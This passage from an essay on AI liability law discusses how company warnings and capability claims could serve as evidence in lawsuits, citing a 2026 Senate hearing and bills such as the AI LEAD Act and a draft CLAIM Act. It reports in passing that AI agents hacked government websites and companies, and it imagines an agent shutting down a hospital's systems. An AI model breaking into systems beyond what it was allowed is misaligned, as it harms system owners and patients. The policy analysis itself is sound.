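A Senate hearing in September 2026 focused on AI agents that break into computer systems. AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their own models hacked government websites and outside companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). If a similar agent later shuts down a hospital's computers, those disclosures will help the hospital show that the developer should have taken precautions, but they won't show how skilled the agent should have been.

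Some warnings count more than others. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave as one reason for resigning that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. That is one employee's account of what his colleagues think, and it describes no particular fault that a company could fix. A disclosure that a specific model broke into a specific kind of system is much better evidence.

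A warning can also protect a company if it tells people how to avoid the danger. A user who reads that the triage app often misses asthma attacks can call an ambulance during one, but a hospital can do little with a general announcement that AI agents are dangerous.

Companies might stop giving warnings if those warnings could be used against them in court. The law can limit this effect by basing liability on what a company should have foreseen as well as what it admitted, so that a company gains less by staying silent. The AI LEAD Act does this in its rules on failure to warn. Ya Libnan reports that senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would make it harder for a company to protect itself by saying nothing.

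Capability claims matter less in cases like the hospital's, because the victims of a rogue agent usually haven't relied on them. Several proposals would help these victims without mentioning capability claims. Hawley wants AI companies to be liable for reckless design, and the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress at the hearing to make developers strictly liable. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

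A capability claim can sometimes be used as evidence both of the quality a company promised and of the danger it knew about. For example, a company might advertise that its agent finds security flaws faster than human experts do. A customer who paid for a security check and got a poor one could cite that claim to argue that the work should have been better, while a hospital that the agent broke into could cite it to argue that the company knew what the agent could do.
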